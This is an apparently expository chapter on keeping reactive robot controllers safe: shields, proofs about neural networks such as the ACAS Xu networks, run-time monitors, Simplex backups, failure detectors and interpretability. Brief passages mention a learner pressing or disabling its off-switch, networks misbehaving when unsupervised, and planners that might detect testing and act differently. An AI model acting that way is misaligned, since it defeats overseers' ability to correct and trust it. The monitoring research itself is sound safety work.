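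A shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or after the policy and replace any unsafe command. A shield placed after the policy also works with a controller that no longer learns. If the policy is still learning, programmers have to decide what it should learn from a blocked action, much as they do with the interruptions that Orseau and Armstrong studied. They can penalise the blocked action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If they credit it, the policy may go on choosing unsafe actions forever, since the shield always corrects them. The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

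The experiments let us compare rules with penalties directly. In one simulation, a neural network learning to drive a car around a block was still crashing at the end of the run when it had only a penalty for crashing. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, it never crashed and learned faster. In a 9×9 grid with bombs, a learner with large penalties instead of a shield never reached the best score. These were small simulations, and for the grids the shield had an exact description of the environment. Shields also need information that the controller may not have. The office robot, for instance, has no sensor to detect which square it is on.

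### Proving properties of a trained network

Verification means trying to prove that a finished controller has a given property. Neural networks are difficult to verify because of their nodes. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero.

Suppose a tiny network steers the office robot by computing

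turn = ReLU(L − R) − ReLU(R − L)

where L and R are the left and right light readings and a positive result means "turn left". To prove that the robot turns left whenever the left reading is higher by at least 0.1, a verifier searches for a counterexample, with L − R ≥ 0.1 and turn ≤ 0. The first condition makes the input to the first node positive and the input to the second negative. The result is therefore L − R, which is at least 0.1, and no counterexample exists. This short calculation covers infinitely many pairs of readings, which no amount of testing could do.

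In larger networks, the condition on the inputs usually leaves many nodes undecided, and each undecided node doubles the number of cases. With 300 nodes there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. The paper's method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities. It lets some nodes temporarily break the max(0, x) rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

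They tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system was originally a table of more than two gigabytes that mapped sensor readings to advice. Its designers had computed the table by planning in advance, so it resembles one of Schoppers's universal plans. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network is used. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

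| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
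| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that engineers had seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can reveal faults like this but can't prove there are none.

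Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual contest between verifiers that included 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved them all, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall, and its makers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The contest is also growing, from eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), to thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks a year later.

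In the main track of the 2026 contest, the best verification tool solved about 94 per cent of 3,373 problems. It scored lower on large image classifiers, with 80 per cent on networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 63 per cent on a set whose proposer had chosen to include very hard cases. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output a proof that another program can check.

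### From one decision to a whole flight

The first property in the table applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both are flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they are approaching each other at over 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than a second, and the advice comes too late to matter. The proof is correct, but it covers only one decision, and whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft respond.

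Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They started from every near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. If a path led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system begins to operate, this showed that the system could fail. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

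The analysis favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. It still found collisions, including in the original system without rounding. With tighter limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft, the analysis proved that the rounded version was safe.

By 2026 the general verifiers could handle some small problems of this kind. One set of benchmarks combines a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a safety certificate into a single network. The certificate defines a set of safe states that the machine never leaves once inside. Three tools solved all twelve problems, each of which describes the machine's state with two to six numbers. The proofs still depend on the model of the machine, so if a real motor is weaker than the modelled one, the machine may leave the set.

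### Layers that are safe only on their own

Layered controllers raise another difficulty, because engineers would like to verify each layer once and then combine them. Suppose a point-sized robot has two layers. When the robot is within 30 centimetres of a wall, the wall layer moves it 20 centimetres away. The edge layer does the same for drops. Engineers prove that the robot never touches a wall when the wall layer is in control, and never goes over an edge when the edge layer is.

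They then give the wall layer priority and put the robot on a ledge 40 centimetres wide, with a wall on its left and a drop on its right. The robot is 25 centimetres from the wall and 15 from the drop, so both layers produce a command. The robot follows the wall layer's command, moves 20 centimetres to the right and falls. Both proofs are still correct, but the one about the edge applies only when the edge layer controls the motors.

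If the edge layer had priority, the robot would move left until it was 5 centimetres from the wall. The wall layer would then send it back to where it started, and it would shuttle between the two positions forever. Both safety properties would hold from this starting point, but a liveness property such as "eventually reaches the end of the ledge" would fail. The fault comes from combining the two rules with this priority and a narrow ledge, not from either layer alone.

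Engineers can verify the layers together with the rule that chooses between them, but the number of states multiplies with each layer, and the timers in a design like Brooks's multiply it further. The 2026 version of the competition's problem format helps by allowing one property to refer to several networks. A solution that takes less computation is to put a shield just before the motors to check the selected command. In the ledge example, it would block the move to the right whichever layer sent it. But the shield needs data on where the edges are, and it can't ensure that the robot makes progress.

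### What a rule leaves out

Shields like those of Alshiekh and colleagues interfere as little as possible, so they permit everything their rules don't forbid. A shield whose only rules keep the office robot charged and away from people's ankles would let it park in front of a fire exit. Rules also apply only to what the machine measures. In G(low → F docked), "low" is a reading from the battery gauge, so a robot whose gauge is stuck at "full" satisfies the formula while its battery goes flat.

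Sometimes the rule is wrong and the controller is acceptable. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, but they found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. They decided this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample shows that a network doesn't satisfy a formula, and a person has to decide which of them to change.

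A reward covers more cases than a list of rules because it scores every trace, including those that nobody foresaw. It can also balance a short delay against a smoother ride. But the score for an unforeseen trace may be badly wrong, and a policy with a high average score can still cause an occasional disaster. With a good enough model of the office, a planner whose goal is a charged battery could look for another way to the dock when the blind went up, whereas a formula doesn't help a robot find a route that its designers left out.

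Rules make up for this by being easier to check. A trace either satisfies a safety property or violates it at a particular step, and a counterexample gives engineers a specific case to examine. Rules can also be combined with rewards. Alshiekh and colleagues would use rules to make a self-driving car stay in lane, stop at red lights and keep to the speed limit, and use learning for the passenger's preferences. In the off-switch world, a shield with the rule G(¬on button) would have stopped A2C from pressing the button, while the reward could still have taught it to reach the goal. The shield would not have prevented A2C from disabling the switch in some other way nobody had thought to forbid.

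### Bounded tasks and open settings

For a task with clear limits, behavioural rules may be all that an overseer needs. ACAS Xu takes seven inputs, two of which select the network, and gives five kinds of advice. It has one kind of accident to prevent, and engineers know the equations of flight well. Bak and Tran's result was discouraging, but it showed that a tighter limit on speed would help. The office robot's task is similarly limited. A careful team could list in an afternoon most of what might happen to a lamp, a dock and a window, and then prove that the robot copes with each event or arrange for someone to prevent it. These proofs don't depend on whether the controller has a goal.

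Most places where people want robots are much harder to describe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the current challenges as scale, the limited range of properties that engineers can express for neural networks, and the difficulty of producing correct and useful abstractions of the environment for reinforcement learning. A kitchen robot receives images, and nobody can write a formula over pixels that means "this pan is hot" or "that is a child". Proofs about image networks usually show something much narrower, such as that tiny changes to a particular picture don't change its label. One benchmark in the 2026 contest, taken from indoor robotics, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Ginsberg's objection to universal plans also applies, since designers who can't list every situation can't write a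 rule for each one.

Some rules work in any kitchen. A robot can directly measure its speed, force and reach, and an arm that can't press hard enough to break a finger won't break one, even if the robot mistakes the finger for something else. This is a good reason to put such limits on every robot, including those that nobody can verify in any other way. But the limits prevent only harms that depend on physical quantities. The same arm could put a metal bowl in a microwave without exceeding any of them. To forbid that, engineers need a component that recognises metal bowls and microwaves, and any proof that the robot obeys the rule then depends on how reliably the component recognises them in kitchens it has never seen.

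## Monitoring a reactive controller at run time

A run-time monitor is a separate component that watches a controller at work and can intervene by raising an alarm or handing over control. It is useful when engineers can't prove in advance that the controller will behave well, as with a robot in a kitchen. A reactive controller has no plan or written reasoning to check, so its monitor relies on the controller's inputs, its actions, their effects and, if the controller is a neural network, its internal activity.

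### Inputs, actions, effects and internal activity

Suppose a monitor compares the office robot's light readings with those from past trips. When someone opens the blind, the reading goes above anything in the winter's records, and the monitor can raise an alarm before the battery runs low. It would raise the same alarm for a brighter bulb over the dock, which would do no harm. Inputs can reveal an unfamiliar situation early, but they don't show whether the controller can cope with it.

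Each command the robot sends at the window is normal, but the robot keeps approaching the glass and turning away, and a monitor needs several repetitions to detect this pattern. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes three such patterns in vision-language-action models. Some robots repeat a failed grasp, sending very similar commands. Others settle into a nearly fixed pose, with commands close to zero, or make large movements that achieve nothing, with large and inconsistent commands. Different models tend to fail in different ways, so a monitor that checks only for frozen robots would miss many failures.

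The effects of a controller's actions are the most direct evidence of trouble, but they usually appear last. A falling battery charge can reveal a problem while there is still time to help, but an alarm triggered by broken glass on the floor comes too late to prevent the damage. Some monitors show camera images to a vision-language model and ask whether the task is going well, which can also be slow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed one such monitor at 2.343 seconds per judgement. A robot that executes fifty commands a second would execute 117 in that time.

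Park and colleagues' detector takes 0.001 seconds because it uses the policy's own internal activity. This activity occurs before the robot carries out the resulting command, so it may reveal a problem before the motors are affected. The office robot's rules have no comparable activity to examine.

### Handing control to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they don't trust. It combines a complex, unverified controller that performs well, a simple, verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. The backup only has to keep the machine safe, not complete its task. Once it takes over, it stays in control until the danger has passed, whereas a shield corrects individual commands.

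*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases its switching rule on two sets of states, admissible and recoverable. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from that state onward. A robot moving at 2 m/s toward a wall ten centimetres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the robot can't stop in time. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup while the state is still recoverable.

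Suppose the backup brakes at a = 2 m/s², the robot is travelling at v = 2 m/s, and the brakes take t = 0.1 s to respond. The robot needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 m

The monitor must act before the robot is within 1.2 metres of the wall. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 1.4 metres. Engineers commonly add such a margin, based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts.

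The distance depends on the robot's speed, the floor, and whether the obstacle is moving. At 1 m/s the robot needs only 0.35 metres, so a fixed limit of 1.4 metres would keep a slow robot out of places it could safely enter. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 1.1 seconds. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 metres in that time, so the robot needs 2.85 metres, plus a margin for the time between checks. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop from 2 m/s, and a monitor that switches at 1.4 metres will not prevent it from hitting a wall.

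Engineers can compute the switching conditions in advance or while the machine runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that conditions computed in advance need little computing power but can be too cautious. Proofs computed on demand give the untrusted controller more freedom, but a small on-board computer may not finish them in time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a vehicle that computes the set of positions it could reach and switches to its backup if that set overlaps an obstacle.

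Checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, as in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related approach in which the machine can always return to the last trajectory it computed to be safe.

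Simplex suits reactive controllers because its decision module can work without information about goals or plans. The module requires a measurable boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, and a backup that works. The office robot's team could define a state as recoverable if the battery holds enough charge to reach the dock, but the backup would then have to find the dock, which the robot can't do when the blind is up. A more realistic backup would stop the robot and call a colleague.

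### Failure detectors for learned policies

A monitor that measures only distance and speed can't detect that a robot is about to put a cup in the wrong place. To catch failures like this, researchers build detectors that estimate whether the current attempt will fail.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a detector called FIPER that needs no examples of failure. One part measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. It has a network with fixed random weights and another trained to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The copy is poor on unfamiliar observations, so a large difference between the outputs is a warning. The other part draws many action sequences from the policy for the same observation and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy because variance can be high even when a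 competent robot is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only if both are too high.

Römer and colleagues tested several alarm rules on five tasks, two of them with real robots. They deliberately changed many of the runs, for example by using blocks of a different size.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time allowed |
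|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, constant thresholds | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The average times exclude failures that the detector missed. *ReAP* (2026), which presents another detector, counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end. On that basis, the averages in the first two rows would be roughly 36 and 62 per cent.

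Many detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. The limit holds only if new successful runs resemble the earlier ones, and it doesn't indicate how many failures the detector will catch. A low limit also requires many runs. If engineers set the threshold at the highest of ten scores, an eleventh run of the same kind has a one in eleven chance of exceeding it. The stricter thresholds in the table have this kind of guarantee, but the sensitive ones that caught 91 per cent of failures don't.

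*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that uses a policy's internal activity and works on tasks the detector was not trained on. On such tasks in simulation, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In two failures on a real robot, the alarm came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

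One likely reason is that training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including when the robot was still doing well. Ma and colleagues went through recordings frame by frame and marked when each failure began. At its most accurate setting, their detector raised alarms before the average start of failure, though many individual alarms could still have been late. On new tasks with OpenVLA, a model that issues one action at a time, the detector did little better than guessing at telling failed runs from successful ones.

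Park and colleagues avoid this labelling work by training their detector to find the most suspicious moments in failed runs. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5. On new tasks, their detector scored 0.83 and 0.89 with two policies in one simulated benchmark, 0.71 in a harder one, and 0.91 and 0.97 on two sets of tasks with a real robot. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use internal features matched to concepts such as "gripper near bowl". With one policy, this halved the false alarms compared with using the raw activity, and the alarm came with a description of what had gone wrong.

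Detectors, like policies, can suffer from distribution shift. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. For one policy, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 on a real robot with new objects and lighting. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

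The most serious doubt about these results is that a run's length alone may be enough to identify failures. In many tests, a successful run stops as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until the time limit. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the detector with a clock that raises an alarm when a run has lasted unusually long. On PushT, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. In a new experiment with 816 runs, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

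FIPER did better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, and the clock never had a significant advantage on that measure. But among PushT runs still in progress after a quarter of the time, FIPER could not reliably distinguish those that would fail. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established that such detectors give useful warning before a failure begins. A clock can still be useful. For example, a ten-minute limit on steering towards light would trigger an alarm for the office robot at the window long before its battery ran out.

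### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Failures were common in these tests, but owners want robots that rarely fail. If a share p of runs fail, the detector catches a share c of the failures, and a share f of successful runs cause a false alarm, then

P(failure | alarm) = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

With FIPER's sensitive thresholds, the detector catches 91 per cent of failures (c = 0.91) and raises false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs (f = 0.35). If half of all runs fail, 72 per cent of alarms are correct. If a better robot fails only once in a hundred runs, the detector catches about nine of the ten failures in 1,000 runs. It also raises about 347 false alarms in the 990 successful runs, so fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms are correct. The stricter thresholds raise the share of correct alarms only to about 4 per cent, and they miss nearly three failures in ten.

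At this failure rate, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about 0.9 per cent of successful runs if it is to catch 91 per cent of failures and have half of its alarms be correct. Ordinary use may produce fewer false alarms than tests with deliberate changes, but it would have to produce far fewer to reach that rate. As the robot becomes more reliable, the false-alarm rate must fall further to keep half of the alarms correct.

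Whether false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If the robot pauses for a second and looks again, 347 pauses in 1,000 runs may be acceptable. If each alarm calls a person, that person will probably start to ignore the alarms. Engineers can also use a sensitive detector to trigger a slower, more accurate check, and call someone only if the check confirms the alarm.

### How far past behaviour predicts future behaviour

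Whether a long record of good behaviour makes monitoring less necessary depends partly on what it shows about an agent's choices in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work this out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent has a world model that correctly predicts the effect of each choice in the old environment, and that the agent picks whatever the model predicts will work best.

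Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have a certain blood pressure. Among these, A works for all 40 and B works for 20. Doctors then want to use the system for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The record doesn't show how the other 60 patients would respond. The system's model might predict that B would work for all 60 and A for none, so B would work for 80 patients in total and A for 40. It might equally predict the reverse, so A would work for 100 and B for 20.

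Expressed as a share of patients, A's advantage over B could therefore be as low as −0.4, and B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's advantage is certain to be above zero, so the observer can't rule out either one. The result would be different if the new situation had been common in the record. For example, if 90 patients had already had that blood pressure, and A had worked for all 90 and B for 45, the observer could rule out B because the other ten patients could not have made up the difference.

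Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the system's model may be slightly wrong about the old environment, the bounds in one calculation fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour does not rule out any choice. Records from several environments can narrow the possibilities.

A reactive controller need not satisfy these assumptions, which makes it more predictable in some ways and less in others. Suppose a reactive system chose treatments from blood pressure alone. It would treat everyone on the second drug as it had treated the original 40, because the readings are the same. The observer could predict the choice with confidence, even though the treatment might be wrong for the new patients. The record wouldn't help the observer predict the choice for a new reading, because two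 lookup tables can have the same outputs for every past reading and different outputs for the next one. The observer also can't assume that either output would be sensible.

Someone with access to the controller can predict its response much better than someone with only a record, because they can give a copy of it the new reading and see what it does. For the office robot, this means shining a bright light at its sensors. Predicting a whole trip is harder because each action changes what the controller senses next, so the prediction also needs a model of the room.

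### Predicting agents that plan and agents that don't

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) is an early comparison of how predictable different kinds of agent are. The agents played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, planned with a learned world model. A third used DRC, the design in which Bush and colleagues later found internal plans. The fourth, trained with IMPALA, had no memory and showed no sign of planning.

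The researchers trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40 per cent when the predictor was given only the board and the current move, and 87 per cent when it was also given MuZero's plan. Access to the internal activity of the DRC and IMPALA agents improved predictions only moderately. It did not help predict whether they would step onto a marked square, possibly because the square had no effect on reward and the networks did not represent it. Internal activity may therefore be little help in predicting behaviour that matters to an overseer but has no effect on the agent's reward.

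Simulation worked better for these two agents. Chung and colleagues ran each one inside a learned model of the game to predict its real moves. With an accurate model, these predictions were better than the ones made for MuZero and Thinker from their plans. When the researchers made the models worse, for example by using a smaller network or by making a quarter of the agent's real moves fail at random, predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans. An agent in a faulty simulation can meet situations that would never occur in the real game, and its responses to them are a poor guide to its real moves. The researchers did not try simulation on MuZero or Thinker, so the comparison doesn't show that planning makes an agent harder to simulate.

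Bush and colleagues trained probes on a DRC agent to predict its move between one and ten steps ahead. The probes did only slightly better than a baseline, even though the agent did plan. Its network represents the route planned through each square, but often not which route the agent will follow first. A monitor that looked for a list of future moves could therefore wrongly report that the agent had no plan.

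### Hidden intentions and short warnings

A strictly reactive controller has no memory, so it responds to a given reading the same way in a test as in use and can't wait for a better moment to misbehave. Even the networks that misbehaved when their supervisor was absent were responding to an input that a tester could vary. A planner with memory could work out that it was being tested and then behave differently. This difference is a good reason to think that reactive controllers are easier to monitor.

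The opposing argument is that reactive controllers give less warning. A monitor could reject a planner's route past a blind corner before the robot set off, but a reactive robot has no route to reject. If someone steps out one metre ahead of it while it is moving at 2 m/s, no monitor can stop it in time. Plans help only if the planner follows them and its model includes the danger, but MuZero's results suggest that plans can make the next few moves much easier to predict.

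Both arguments seem right, and their importance depends on how quickly harm follows a mistake. The office robot takes many minutes to run its battery flat, so an alarm based on effects is enough. A fast or strong robot needs limits on speed and force that don't depend on a warning.

The argument about hidden intentions is also weaker for large networks, because nobody can test every possible image and a network with memory may respond differently to the same image at different times. Such a network may also contain a plan, as the Sokoban agent did, but a monitor can't use the plan for early warning until someone works out how the network stores it.

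## Interpreting a controller that may contain no goal

An engineer who searches a controller for its goal may find none, but can still learn which inputs affect which actions, which layer is in control, and where a small change in input switches the behaviour. For the office robot, the engineer can read all of this in the code. A large network also has inputs that affect its actions and points where its behaviour switches, but nobody can read them directly from its weights.

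### Showing people which layer is in command

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether people understand a reactive robot better when they can see which of its behaviours is active. Their small tracked robot, R5, searches a space for people. It has six prioritised behaviours, called drives: sleep, protect the motors, scan ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid an imminent collision, and roam. A screen showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted each one as it ran. Nobody explained the diagram to the observers.

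In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and 23 of them also saw the diagram. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol, 27 of them with the diagram switched on. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who did not know which group each person was in, gave each person's answers an accuracy score out of 6.

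| | Video, no diagram | Video, diagram | In person, no diagram | In person, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The diagram nearly doubled the accuracy scores, but many people still misunderstood the robot. One observer with a technical degree suggested that it was making a three-dimensional map and might then throw something into a bucket. The diagram also made people who watched the video more likely to say that the robot was thinking. The difference was smaller among people who watched in person and could be due to chance.

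People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. In the in-person experiment, 89 per cent of those with the diagram said they understood the objective, yet their average score was only 59 per cent of the maximum. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), reports that no later experiment exceeded that score. Making the robot describe its own processing aloud greatly increased people's confidence that they understood it, and Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019), Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues found that showing a similar diagram on a phone screen, next to the live image of the robot, made people more willing to trust such a robot in their homes, but an overseer would need to know whether that trust was justified.

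The labels on such a display also matter. R5's "detect human" drive responds to heat, so an animal could also trigger it. Labelling the office robot's third layer "return to charger" would reinforce the mistake people made all winter. The label "steer towards brightest light" would help a colleague predict what happens when someone raises the blind.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

A trained network has no named layers to display, but engineers can train something more readable to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that produces a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions about the input that ends in an action. It works as follows:

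1. Engineers train a network in the usual way. They also need an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows each action a in each situation s.
2. They run the network and record each situation along with the action it chose.
3. They fit a tree to these records, giving more weight to situations where a bad choice would be costly.
4. They run the tree. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached, so they record what the network would have done there and add this to the data.
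5. They fit a new tree to all the data, repeat the process many times, and keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 is V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward expected if the network keeps control. Suppose V(s) is 10 for a delivery robot both on an open floor and at the top of a staircase. The worst action on the open floor would reduce the expected total to 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. The worst action at the staircase would reduce it to 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER therefore draws the staircase a hundred times as often as the open floor when it fits the tree, so a tree that fits the sample well has to choose the right action at the staircase.

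This weighting keeps the trees small. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while a tree built the same way but without the weights needed 7,967. A tree with a single question could balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189.

Trees also make it easy to find where behaviour switches. In Pong, Bastani and colleagues took less than three seconds per situation to calculate how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. On a network playing the same game, the network verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

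The reward figures don't measure how faithfully a tree copies the network. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy matches the network at every step but one and earns nothing, while another differs from it at every step but one and earns almost the full reward. VIPER would select the second policy, which is the better controller but a very poor explanation of the network.

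Bastani and colleagues found a smaller mismatch in their simplified version of Pong. A 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver showed that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network did not fail there. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed this fault to the network, and could just as easily have missed a real one. The mismatch matters less if the tree replaces the network. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses.

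Large trees are also hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind one of VIPER's decisions, but can't work through a deep tree unaided to predict what it will do. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that other trees can balance size and performance better than VIPER's. The Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so it can't be used to explain how a network extracts them from an image.

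### Objects inside a CoinRun network

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to study how it uses images. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, did this for a network that played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The network had no memory. From each frame, it produced probabilities for the possible moves and a value, its estimate of the chance of completing the level.

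"Understanding RL Vision" examined a network trained to play the video game CoinRun. It used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's internal activity raises or lowers a particular output, and grouped related activity into features that responded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. These features helped explain individual mistakes. The network failed about one level in 200, and one failure happened because an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. In another level, the network's estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature.

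To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had some other way to detect buzzsaws.

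Hilton and colleagues found clear features only in networks trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged about 20 per cent of features interpretable, on average, in networks trained on 100 levels, and about 84 per cent in networks trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven". If the link holds, the narrowly trained robots most likely to fail in new surroundings may also be the hardest to interpret.

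Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents generally ignored a coin that was not in its usual place. So if a network has a feature that responds to coins and raises the estimated chance of success, that is not evidence that the network is pursuing coins.

### Cheese channels in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals in another of Langosco and colleagues' networks. The network had learned to guide a mouse to cheese that, during training, was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

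They first looked for what determined whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a simple formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, though only the number of steps should matter to a mouse taking the best route. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it.

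About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found eleven channels with high values near the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the point where the routes separated changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely move changed in only 11 per cent.

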